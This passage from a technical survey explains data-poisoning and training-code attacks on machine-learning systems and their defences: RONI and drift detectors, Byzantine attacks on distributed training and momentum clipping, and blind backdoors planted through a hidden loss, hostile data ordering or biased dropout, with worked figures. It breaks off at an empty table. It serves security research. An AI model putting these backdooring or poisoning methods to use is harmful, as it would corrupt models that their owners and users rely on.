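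Nelson later repeated the test with 100 messages in each set and a threshold based on how much the impact of ordinary messages varies. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, along with 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without an attack, this filtering lowered the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it recognised from 80% to 87%.

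RONI did much worse against focused attacks, which try to block one particular future message. For example, a company might send spam containing the words it expects in a competitor's bid. The trusted messages probably include nothing like that bid, so the test detects little harm. RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25% when he knew all of them. In the second case, SpamBayes still recognised only 21% of the targeted messages as legitimate.

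A slow attack could exploit the fact that RONI tests each example separately. Suppose the shop tests each night's traffic as a batch on 1,000 trusted requests, evenly spread from 40 to 120 characters. It accepts the batch if the new model flags at most 1% more of them than the previous night's model. An attacker who sends 10,000 of the 100,000 daily requests, each with 118 characters, raises the weekly average by 0.54 characters a night. The lower limit rises with it, so on the first night the detector flags about 0.7% of the trusted requests, and the batch passes, as do the next six. After those seven nights, the average is 83.8, and the detector flags almost 5% of the trusted requests. Comparing each new model with the original one would have stopped the attack on the second night.

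But that comparison would also block the genuine change after the new search page. The first day of longer requests would raise the average from 80 to 84.3, and the detector would then flag 5.4% of the trusted requests. The shop would first have to replace the trusted requests with newer examples, so someone would have to decide that the longer requests are honest. Nelson notes a similar problem for spam filters, where RONI may reject a new type of spam that a user has labelled correctly.

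### Drift detectors that resist poisoning

Some systems keep the classifier unchanged until a separate drift detector detects a change. These detectors usually monitor the classifier's error rate or the statistics of the incoming data. An early sign of change triggers a warning, and the system starts collecting recent examples. If the change grows, the system replaces the old classifier with one trained on those examples.

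An attacker who sets off this alarm can do a lot of damage, because the new classifier learns from data collected over a short period, and the attacker may have supplied much of it.

Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors measure how much the data have changed without examining the content of the new examples. They divide the attacks into two kinds:

- Instance-based poisoning inserts separate corrupted examples, for instance with false labels. It does not trigger a false drift alarm, but it can slow or exaggerate the response to a real drift.
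- Concept-based poisoning inserts examples that fit together like a genuine new pattern. Filters for outliers miss them, and they can cause false alarms or cancel the response to a real drift.

Poisoned examples can also waste an expert's time. If the expert can label only some of the data, the system selects the examples that seem most informative, and poisoned examples seem informative because they are new. The expert may recognise every poisoned example and still have no time left to label the others.

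The drift detector that Korycki and Krawczyk propose is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with one layer for the measurements, one for the class label and a hidden layer between them. The network assigns an energy E to each combination of values, and the probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), so familiar combinations have low energy. To test a new example, the network computes the hidden values from its measurements and label, then reconstructs both from the hidden values. The error is

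R = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²],

where x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructions, and yₖ is 1 for the example's class and 0 for the others. Because the label is included, the error can also rise when familiar measurements start to arrive with different labels.

One odd example shouldn't count as drift, so the detector averages R over each small batch and fits a straight line to the averages of recent batches. If four batches have average errors of 0.20, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.21, the slope is 0.002 per batch. If the averages are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the slope is 0.05, which suggests the data are moving away from what the network has learned.

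The network also learns from each batch, so poisoned examples can change it too. Korycki and Krawczyk modified its training step and energy function to reduce their influence. They report that the detector was highly robust on streams with all or only a few of the labels. Their measure, Relative Loss of Robustness, combines performance at several levels of poisoning into one number. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it can hide a sharp failure at one level.

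The design seems best suited to scattered bad examples and sudden false patterns. If the attacker changes his data slowly, the network may learn each small change before the error rises noticeably. If he introduces a false pattern as gradually as a genuine drift, with believable labels, the limit set by δ applies to this detector too.

### What each defence needs from outside the stream

Every defence in the table depends on something that can't be verified from the stream alone. Some weaknesses in the last column are inferred from how the methods work rather than taken from published attacks.

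| Defence | What it needs from outside | Cost when the change is honest | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by time slices | an assumption that attacks are brief | about two days' delay with 25 slices and V = 0.35 | long-lasting poison, or points that every slice accepts |
| Sharing between sites | honest partners, not all poisoned | may remove traffic that is normal only locally | poison that looks harmless everywhere |
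| RONI | correctly labelled, current test data | rejects some changes until the test data include them | small steps, or an attack on one future message |
| Poisoning-resistant drift detector | labels for some data, and an assumption that poison is a small share | waits for a trend over several batches | a false pattern that grows like real drift |

The same is true of earlier defences. Kloft and Laskov's false positive safeguard needs requests known to be honest, and ANTIDOTE needs mostly clean traffic. Nijsse and colleagues rely on the physics of the plant, which helps because physical laws do not drift.

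A learner can also wait for better information. The shop could delay training on each day's requests for two weeks, until staff know which came from real customers. If honest requests were growing by one character a day, the average would fall another 14 characters behind. With lengths spread evenly over 80 characters, the detector would flag an additional 17.5% of honest requests.

It may be easier to ask the shopkeeper, who knows whether the site has a new search page. An attacker who can only send requests cannot add a page to the site, but he can wait for a real one and send poisoned requests while the detector is adapting to it. Many genuine changes also start outside the shop, for example when an advertiser adds tracking codes to its links, and the shopkeeper may not know about them.

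## When participants compute part of the update themselves

The shop's attacker chooses what to send, but the shop's own program decides what to learn from it. In distributed training, an attacker can do part of the learning himself. Many participants each compute an update from their own data, and a server combines the results:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + A(u₁, …, uₙ).

Here uᵢ is participant i's update, and A is the server's rule for combining updates, often an average. The full update rule consists of A and the program each participant should run to compute uᵢ. In the shop with fifty branches, a dishonest branch manager can commit model poisoning by skipping that program and submitting any numbers he wants. Headquarters receives only the numbers, so it cannot check whether they came from real traffic.

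### Learning which programs launch which

The security company F-Secure studied such attacks on a detector that learns from many computers which programs normally launch which others. A web browser often opens a PDF reader, for example, but Microsoft Word hardly ever starts the Windows command prompt, and when it does, the cause may well be a malicious document sent by email. The detector looks for two common programs in a rare combination. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, give the score of a pair, apart from some small constants, as

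score = N·c_ab/(c_a·c_b),

where c_ab is the number of times program a launched program b, c_a counts all launches by a, c_b counts all launches of b, and N is the total number of launches. The score compares the pair's count with the count that chance alone would produce, and a low score is suspicious. Category 1 contains the 90% of launches with the highest scores, category 2 the next 9%, category 3 the next 0.9%, and so on up to category 10.

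Each computer regularly sends a table of its counts to a server. The server adds up the tables, recalculates the scores and thresholds, and sends the new model back.

Suppose there are 22 million launches in all, 40,000 of them by program a and 50,000 of them launches of program b. Chance would produce about 91 launches of b by a. If there was only one, the score is 0.011. An attacker who has taken control of a and wants it to launch b unnoticed can change this in three ways:

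- He can raise the pair's count. If his computer reports 1,000 extra launches of b by a, the score rises to about 10.5.
- He can report negative counts for other pairs that contain a or b. If this cuts c_a to 400 and c_b to 500, the score rises to about 110.
- He can leave the pair alone and report launches of unrelated pairs with even lower scores. These fill the bottom of the distribution, so the thresholds fall and his pair moves to a less suspicious category.

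Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, tried all three attacks from a single computer in a network of 247 computers that reported about 22.5 million launches in a day. The attacker knew the previous model but not what the other computers would report next. The attack succeeded about half the time when he raised the pair's count by exactly the amount he had calculated, and every time when he raised it by 20% more than that.

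Negative counts worked in 70% to 80% of cases, but they were hard to calculate and sometimes made the score negative, which put the pair of programs in the most suspicious category. The server can also reject them with a single line of code, because the number of times one program launches another can't be negative.

No such test exists for the other two methods, since any positive count might be true. With the third method, 9,047 invented launches, a tenth of what an average computer reported in a day, moved one pair from category 6 to category 4. Moving another pair from category 5 to category 2 took 345,466 invented launches, nearly four times the average, but one honest computer had reported 5.6 million launches. Tables from honest computers varied so much that an unusual table was weak evidence of an attack.

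### Defences for the launch detector

Marchal and colleagues tested defences on 3,149 tables from one day, with five rare pairs as targets. Some defences replace the sum with the median count for each pair, or with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the largest counts. The server can also give every computer the same total weight. For the median and the trimmed mean, it must include only the computers that reported the pair, because the count is zero on almost all the others.

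Two further defences discard suspicious tables before adding up the rest. AUROR, an earlier method, repeatedly divides the tables into two groups and rejects those that often fall in the smaller one. F-Secure's method, EE-detection, measures what share of a computer's launches fall into each category from 2 to 10, and what share come from the largest single pair in that category. It fits an elliptical boundary around the values of these 18 measures in honest tables and rejects any table whose values fall outside it.

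The table gives the results when the attacker raised the target pair's count. An attack succeeded if the pair reached category 1 or 2.

| Defence | One attacking computer | Several attacking computers | Average change in category without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sum) | 5 of 5 attacks succeed | 5 of 5 succeed with 5 computers | 0 |
| Equal weights | 4 of 5 succeed | 5 of 5 succeed with 5 computers | 0.75 |
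| Median | none succeed | 4 of 5 succeed with 5 computers, all with 10 | 0.92 |
| Trimmed mean, largest 50% removed | none succeed | 4 of 5 succeed with 5 computers, all with 10 | about 1 |
| AUROR | finds 87–100% of poisoned tables | finds 14–94% with 50 computers | 0.26 |
| EE-detection | finds all poisoned tables | finds 98–100% with 50 computers | 0.14 |

The median failed against five attacking computers because only one to five honest computers had reported each target pair. The attackers made up 0.16% of the network but were usually a majority of the computers reporting the pair. The median and the trimmed mean also did damage when there was no attack, moving some pairs by up to five categories. None of the ways of combining the tables fully protected against the third method, which involved many unrelated pairs, but EE-detection again found every poisoned table.

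EE-detection's results depend on how strict it is. The setting used for the results in the table wrongly rejected 6.1% of honest tables. A more lenient setting rejected only 0.1% and, in a smaller trial, still found 99.5% of the poisoned tables. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes a three-month live test in which F-Secure used the lenient setting. The detector discarded about 40 of more than 40,000 tables a day. F-Secure investigated 20 computers whose tables the detector had repeatedly rejected. Most were doing something unusual but legitimate, such as server maintenance, and three were running malicious programs for security tests or analysis.

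As far as F-Secure knew, nobody attacked the system during those three months, so the live test measured the defence's drawbacks but not how well it protected the system. An attacker who knew the 18 measures would try to shape his counts to stay inside the boundary, but the simulated attacks did not include this.

Kirichenko and colleagues had also suggested comparing each computer's table with its earlier ones. Marchal and colleagues considered this too demanding for a model that retrains often on many tables. Researchers who study distributed gradient descent now disagree mainly over the use of such histories.

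### One false update against an average

In distributed gradient descent, each participant estimates the gradient on some of its own examples, and the server averages the estimates before taking a step. Suppose four honest participants send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 for one parameter, with an average of 1. A fifth wants the overall average to be −10. He sends −54, and

(0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.4 − 54)/5 = −10.

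When a server averages updates from n participants, one attacker can make the average equal any target T by sending nT minus the sum of the other updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single attacker can similarly control any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights. They assume that the attacker sees the honest updates first. An attacker who can't see them cannot hit a target exactly, but can still ruin the average by sending an enormous number. Researchers call participants who may send anything at all Byzantine, a term from the theory of distributed computing.

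The median of the five numbers is 0.9, so the false one does no harm. But the median can fail when honest participants disagree. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The average of the honest gradients is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the update goes in the wrong direction.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks one participant's whole update. If it has to tolerate f hostile participants, it gives each update the score

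s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ,

and uses the update with the lowest score. In the example with −54, n is 5 and f is 1, so only the two nearest updates count. The score of 0.9 is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the score of 1.0 is 0.10, and the score of −54 is about 6,000. Krum picks 0.9.

Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would be unsafe. One attacker could send a huge update to drag the average away, and a second could send that average, which would be chosen because it minimizes the total. Krum ignores distant updates when it scores each one, so the first attacker can't help the second.

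Krum's proof requires n, the number of participants, to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of hostile ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later relaxed this with a small change to Krum, so that just under half the participants can be hostile. The proof also requires the noise in the honest estimates to be small compared with the gradient, which is harder to achieve. With 50 participants, 12 of them hostile, the gradient must be about 24 times as long as the typical error of one participant's estimate. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so this condition eventually fails unless participants use ever larger batches of examples.

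### Small errors that add up

Krum and the median look for updates that lie far from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, designed an attack that stays close. The attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from the data of the participants they control. They then all send

μ + zσ,

with z small enough that some honest updates lie further out. In one example, the attackers control 24 of 50 participants and need two honest ones beyond their value to make it the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate z = 1.75, the point beyond which 4% of a bell curve lies. But only 26 participants are honest, so on average just one of them would lie that far out. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, give a version of the formula that counts only the honest participants, and it yields about 1.43.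 The mistake made little difference to the experiments, which used shifts of 1 or 1.5 standard deviations.

Such a shift does little in one round, but the attackers repeat it in the same direction. Suppose random noise and the attack each move a parameter by about σ per round. Over 100 rounds, the noise partly cancels and moves the parameter about 10σ in total, while the attack can move it 100σ. Honest gradients pull the parameter back once it has moved, as honest requests pulled back the centroid, but the model may still settle at a poor value. To check that accumulation was the cause, Özfatura and colleagues reversed the shift every other round, and training converged normally.

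In the main test, 51 participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, and about 20% of them shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the classifier was right 59.6% of the time. In relative terms, the attack reduced this accuracy by 66% with Krum, 45% with a trimmed mean and 52% with Bulyan, a method that combines the two. Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift. Krum may adopt a single hostile update in full, and accuracy with it fell by a third when only 5% of the participants were hostile. Returning to averaging isn't safe, though, because an attacker who expects it can send an extreme value such as −54.

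### Using each participant's history

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, traced the weakness to rules that treat every round separately. They considered any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the participants' names in each round. The median and Krum both belong to this class. For every such method, they proved that there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of the order of

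δσ²/m,

where δ is the hostile share, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and m measures how sharply the loss curves. More rounds do not remove this error.

The theorem shows that each method fails on some problem, but not necessarily on every one. It also requires at least 4(1 + ln t) hostile participants for t rounds, or 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't strictly cover small networks like the ones in the experiments. Remembering past rounds helps only if the same participants are hostile throughout. If the attacker can take over different participants in each round, the lower bound applies to methods with memory too.

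Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that each participant send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁.

Random errors partly cancel in this average, while a shift that always points the same way remains. The standard deviation of honest updates eventually falls to about 23% of its original value with β = 0.9, and to about 7% with β = 0.99. An attacker who wants to stay within normal variation must shrink the shift by the same factor.

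The server then combines the averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v and moves to

v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

Each participant can move the result by at most τ/n. If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the five numbers 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −54 contribute −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.4 and −0.5. These average −0.1, so the new result is 0.9. Unlike Krum, clipping uses every update.

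With a suitable rule for combining the averages, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the mean squared gradient falls towards zero in proportion to

σ√((1/n + δ)/T)

after T rounds. They assumed that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. They also proved that clipping is a suitable rule when at most 10% of the participants are hostile, and they thought a closer analysis could raise that figure. But their bound on its squared error is very loose. With 10% hostile participants, it is 400 times the squared spread of the honest updates. The theorem therefore promises convergence in the long run, but it gives no useful limit on the damage in a run of ordinary length.

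The experiments used a larger share of hostile participants than the proof covers, with 5 out of 25, or 11 for one of the attacks. Momentum generally helped every combining rule tested. Against "A Little Is Enough" and the attack from *Fall of Empires*, clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers.

### Attackers who use the same history

Özfatura and colleagues argued that these results gave a false sense of security, because the older attacks aimed at the current honest average while the server clipped around the previous result. Participants receive every new model, so an attacker who knows the learning rate can calculate the previous result from the last two models. He can then send an update close enough to it that clipping leaves the update unchanged.

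Their attack adds a shift at right angles to the previous result. Momentum makes that result change slowly, so the shifts in successive rounds point in nearly the same direction and add up. The smoothing that exposes the older attacks therefore helps this one. In image classification, the attack lowered accuracy by up to 33%. It also worked against the trimmed mean and a version of the median. The attackers knew all the honest participants' data, far more than a dishonest branch manager would know.

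As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues divide the participants into groups and clip their updates one group after another. Each group's result becomes the reference point for the next, so an attacker can't predict which one the server will use for his update. The defense worked against their own attack and the older ones.

Histories also help less when only some participants take part in each round, as often happens with phones. If 20 of 100 participants are hostile and the server picks 10 at random, the attackers will have a majority in about four rounds in a thousand, and no combining rule that relies on an honest majority is safe in those rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) restores the honest majority by storing each participant's last momentum and including it in the calculation when that participant is absent. But the stored values go out of date, which adds errors.

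Two papers from 2026 further refined the combination of momentum and robust averaging. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* applied momentum twice, and training remained stable with 8 hostile participants out of 20. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik combined momentum with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. They used this combination with Muon, a recent training method that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

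With 5 hostile participants out of 25, an attack that adapted to the training lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 74%. Accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell further, from 72% to 25%. In another test, the attacker tried four false updates against the defence in each round before choosing one. Accuracy fell to 36.5% with the geometric median and to 10%, the level of random guessing, with plain averaging.

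Muon reached much higher accuracy under attack than older training methods, but mostly because it also learned better when there was no attack. When Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a simpler method from the same trained model, the attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points less with Muon than with the simpler method.

They also drop the assumption that all honest participants have similar data. Their bound then includes an error that no amount of training removes, which agrees with earlier impossibility results. In their tests, where 8 of the 25 participants were hostile, accuracy was 90% when the participants had similar pictures and 69% when they had very different ones. Momentum cannot solve this problem because it averages out random noise but not lasting differences. If one of the shop's branches has customers who always send long requests, a longer history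 makes that honest branch stand out more.

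## Altered training code: a hidden objective, a chosen data order and a biased dropout

A dishonest participant in distributed training can falsify only his own contribution. Someone who can change the training program itself doesn't need false data or false contributions. This is logic corruption in the strict sense, and most of the published experiments on it concern neural networks trained on a stored data set. That may not look like online learning, but the program never fits the whole data set at once. It takes a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch, usually going through the data many times. Each pass through the data is an epoch. The update is the one that the shop's classifier applied to live requests, repeated over stored data:

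θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇Lₖ(θₖ),

where Lₖ is the average loss on batch k. An attacker can corrupt this update even when every stored example is authentic. In outline, the program repeats five steps:

1. choose the next batch;
2. run the network on it, with some units switched off at random;
3. compute the loss;
4. compute the gradient;
5. change the weights.

Researchers have published attacks on almost every one of these steps.

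### A second objective in the loss

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who secretly changes the code that computes the loss, for example by contributing to an open-source library. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attacker knows only the model's general task, such as recognising objects in photographs.

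Honest code compares the network's answers for a batch with the correct labels and returns the result, ℓ_main. The altered code also makes copies of some of the examples, adds a trigger to each copy, such as a few coloured pixels, and gives the copies the label that the attacker wants. It computes a second loss on these copies, ℓ_hidden, and returns

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_hidden.

The rest of the program is unchanged but now trains the network for both goals. The altered copies exist only in memory, so inspecting the stored data won't reveal them.

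The difficulty lies in choosing α₀ and α₁. If α₁ is too small, the network never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network does its real job badly and the owner may notice. The right balance depends on data and a model that the attacker cannot see. His code therefore calculates the weights during training with the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). If g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the two losses, MGDA finds the α₀ and α₁ that

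minimise ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g₀ = (2, 0) and g₁ = (−1, 1). Equal weights give a combined gradient of (0.5, 0.5). A small step against it lowers the main loss but leaves the hidden loss unchanged, because (0.5, 0.5)·(−1, 1) = 0. MGDA's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give (0.2, 0.6). Its dot product with either gradient is 0.4, so both losses fall at the same rate.

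The hidden goals ranged from a fixed wrong answer to an entirely different task.

| Normal task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Normal accuracy, without and with the attack | Accuracy on the hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | nine pixels | answers "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognising objects, pretrained | one pixel | answers "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
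| Recognising objects, pretrained | a toy in the scene | answers "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | pixel pattern | adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces | one pixel | identifies four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | a director's name | calls the review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the pretrained object recognisers for only five more epochs, which they compare to a daily model update. This test is the closest of theirs to online learning. In the film-review test, the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger, because anyone who mentions the director sets it off. The face-counting attack is less blind than the others, because to train the network to recognise four people, the code has to find out who is in each training picture, either from information stored with the picture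 or by running a classifier.

MGDA seems to have helped less than the paper suggests. The paper states that MGDA improved normal accuracy on two-digit numbers by at least 3% over fixed weights, but it reports 96.0% with MGDA and 94.5% with fixed weights. With equal fixed weights, the model also learned both hidden tasks to about 93% or 94% accuracy. Still, an attacker who can't test his code on the victim's data has good reason to prefer MGDA, because it adjusts the weights automatically.

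The attack needs additional passes through the network, which take time and memory. The attacker can reduce this overhead by waiting until the network has almost finished learning, or by attacking only a tenth of the batches. An owner would notice the slowdown only if he knew how long the training should take. Ordinary software tests would not have helped much either, because the tests in three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also got backdoored models past the existing kinds of backdoor defence by adding a third term to the loss.

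### Checking the computation against a trusted graph

Their own defence checks for the extra computation. To calculate a gradient, a library such as PyTorch builds a computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from a batch to its loss. With unaltered code, an image classifier's graph contains one run of the network and one loss. The hidden objective adds a second run, on the altered copies, which joins the first just before the end of the graph.

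An expert builds, checks and signs the untampered graph. During training, the program compares its current graph with the signed one at every iteration, because the attack can work even if it affects only some batches. Counting calls to the loss function would not be enough, since attackers can write their own loss function.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype but give no detection rates. They assume that the attacker can alter only the loss code and that nobody tampers with the signed graph. They know of no efficient way for such an attacker to change the model without changing the graph.

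The graph check may miss attacks that poison the batch. In some libraries the loss code runs the network on the batch, so altered code could first overwrite a few of the inputs and labels, then compute one ordinary loss. The operations would be the same as in honest training, so the graph would probably match. In their tests, poisoning batches this way worked less well than balancing two losses, but they did not try it against the graph check.

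### Why the order of the data matters

Most training programs shuffle the examples before each epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, studied what happens when an attacker chooses the order. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the update above with randomly chosen batches.)

The order matters because the program calculates each gradient using the model as the previous step left it. For example, if the shop's average-out detector has a learning rate of 0.1 and an average of 80 characters, a request of 60 characters followed by one of 100 moves the average to 78 and then to 80.2. The same requests in the opposite order move it to 82 and then to 79.8.

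For a general model, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting point θ₀. After the first step, the model is at θ₀ − ηg₁. There the gradient of the second batch is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ contains the second derivatives of its loss and measures how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. The two steps together give

θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

If the batches swap places, the last term becomes η²H₁g₂ and everything else stays the same. In the shop's case the second derivative is 1 and the gradient is the average minus the request, so the last term is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 in one order and −0.2 in the other. Over an epoch of N batches, the same calculation gives

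θ_N ≈ θ₀ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ.

Unlike the first sum, the double sum depends on the order of the batches. It has one term for every pair of batches, or 499,500 terms for 1,000 batches. Each term is small, but an attacker can look for an order in which many of them point in a similar direction.

Reordering the data would hardly affect the shop's detector. Suppose an attacker sorted each day's 100,000 honest requests from shortest to longest before they reached an average-out detector with n = 700,000. If the request lengths were spread evenly from 40 to 120 characters, the detector's average would be about 0.13 characters too high after the first day, and never more than about one character too high however long the attack continued. Neural networks are more vulnerable because the second derivatives of the loss differ from batch to batch and change as the network learns.

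Shumailov and colleagues analyse a model with one parameter whose gradients follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If all the second derivatives lie between m and M, sorting the gradients is sure to raise the expected size of the order-dependent term when

σ/μ ≥ √π(M/m − 1).

This explains why sorting single examples should do more harm than sorting whole batches. Averaging 32 random examples into a batch leaves μ unchanged but divides σ by about 5.7. The result gives only the size of one term, so we have to look at the experiments to see the effect on accuracy.

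### What a hostile order can do

The attacker in these experiments controls the flow of data, for instance through the software that picks the batches or the system that reads the disk. He doesn't need to see the victim's model. During the first epoch he only observes the batches and trains his own smaller model on them. He then ranks the examples by their loss on this model. Sorting by loss takes much less computation than working with the order-dependent term, and examples with a large loss tend to have large gradients.

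The attacker can sort the data from low to high or high to low, or alternate between the two ends. The table shows the range of test accuracy over four such orders, with batches of 32. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles grouped by topic.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Whole batches reordered, same data every epoch | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
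| Whole batches reordered, data drawn afresh every epoch | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
| Single examples reordered, same data every epoch | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |
| Single examples reordered, data drawn afresh every epoch | 11–35% | 57–62% | 50–89% |

The second row probably overstates the effect of order. Normal training crops and rotates each picture differently in every epoch, which makes the pictures harder to memorise. In this version of the attack, the victim kept receiving the pictures as they had looked in the first epoch. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures rose from 96% to more than 99% while its test accuracy fell, which suggests memorisation. When the pictures varied again, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and at most three on CIFAR-100.

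Reordering individual examples does far more damage. When the attacker reused the same pictures, the best image models came from the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing training, and models from almost all later epochs did no better than random guessing. But an owner who tests such a model will immediately see that something is wrong.

A short attack is harder to recognise. In the case Shumailov and colleagues report, sorting whole batches from low to high loss during only the tenth epoch of training left the model about 3% less accurate at epoch 100.

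### A backdoor from genuine pictures

They also planted a backdoor without adding a single altered picture. The update sees the examples in a batch only through their combined gradient, and different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker therefore works out the gradient that pictures with a trigger and a false label would produce, and searches for genuine pictures that

minimise ‖∇L(triggered pictures) − ∇L(genuine pictures)‖².

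An exact search would take far too long, so he draws 300 random batches and uses the best match.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole picture. An attacker with access to the victim's model got the chosen label for 91% of triggered pictures, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes. An attacker without that access got 56% in the same setting and 68% with larger batches. The rate was about 10% without an attack and above 99% when the attacker openly added triggered pictures. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed.

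The result depended strongly on the trigger. With a pattern of nine white lines, the success rate was only 34% when the attacker had access to the model and 18% without it. Besides reordering the data, the attacker replaces batches, so the network sees some pictures repeatedly and others not at all. A log of the pictures used in each epoch would reveal this, although each picture is genuine.

*BadSampler* (2024) adapts the idea to federated learning. A dishonest participant keeps his data clean but chooses the order in which his local program uses them, so the server receives an update computed from unaltered data.

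In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ordered the first 100 training examples to push a layer's weights down, hoping that many of its units would then output zero for every input and stop learning. On 60,000 handwritten digits, accuracy after five epochs fell only slightly, from 95.9% to 95.0%. Each figure comes from one run, and ordering 20 examples did more harm than ordering 50, so chance may account for part of the drop. The researchers did much more damage by adding 200 artificial digits, a form of data poisoning that reduced accuracy to about 86% to 88% in most cases.

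### The right number of dropped units, but the wrong ones

Dropout is a common way to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few of its units. During training, a dropout layer switches units off at random with probability r. It turns a unit's value h into

h′ = mh/(1 − r),

where m is 0 for a dropped unit and 1 for a kept one. With r = 0.5, the usual setting, the layer drops about half the units and doubles the rest. After training, all the units stay on.

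In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) designed attacks in which the attacker chooses which units to drop. The attacker drops as many units as the owner asked for, and every output is either zero or twice the input, so any single output could have come from a normal dropout layer.

A crude choice, always dropping the first half of the examples in each batch, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82.8% to 79.4%. Dropping the units with the largest values reduced the model to random guessing, because those units carry most of what distinguishes one class from another. Accuracy fell to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100. The attack was much weaker when the owner had chosen a low dropout rate.

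An attacker who knows the labels can target a single class. Dropping every unit for each picture of an apple stops the network from learning anything about apples. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the network's recall for apples (the share of real apples it recognised) from 80.2% to zero. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points because apples are one of 100 classes.

The subtlest version sets aside a tenth of the units in the last dropout layer. The attacker keeps them switched off for nearly all the training images and turns them on for only a handful, all from the target class. On CIFAR-100, this means four or five images of apples in the whole of training. The units learn to predict "apple" and very little else. After training, when every unit is on, they bias the network towards that class, while the other nine tenths keep it working normally.

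With VGG-16, a standard image network, precision for apples (the share of pictures labelled "apple" that really are apples) fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Recall rose to 98.0%, and overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the normal 60.9%. For every 100 apples, the normal network recognised 80 and mislabelled 18 other pictures as apples, while the attacked network recognised 98 and mislabelled 110. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the 92 extra false apples can lower accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and the 18 extra correct answers offset some of this.

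These figures compare the best attacked run with the average of five normal ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that attackers can repeat the training and deliver the run they prefer. That is plausible for a dishonest cloud provider, but not for someone who has only planted a bad dropout layer in a library. Their other tests suggest that the effect isn't just the result of picking a lucky run. On CIFAR-10, showing the separated units ten pictures of planes in one early epoch cut the precision for planes by an average of about 20 points over five runs. On handwritten digits, the attack had very little effect at its normal strength.

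Another version of the attack doesn't need labels. The altered layer groups similar examples within a batch and treats a group of ten as if it were one class. This usually biased the network towards the most common class in the group, but the attacker couldn't choose which class that was.

### Access, damage and traces

| | Hidden objective | Chosen data order | Biased dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
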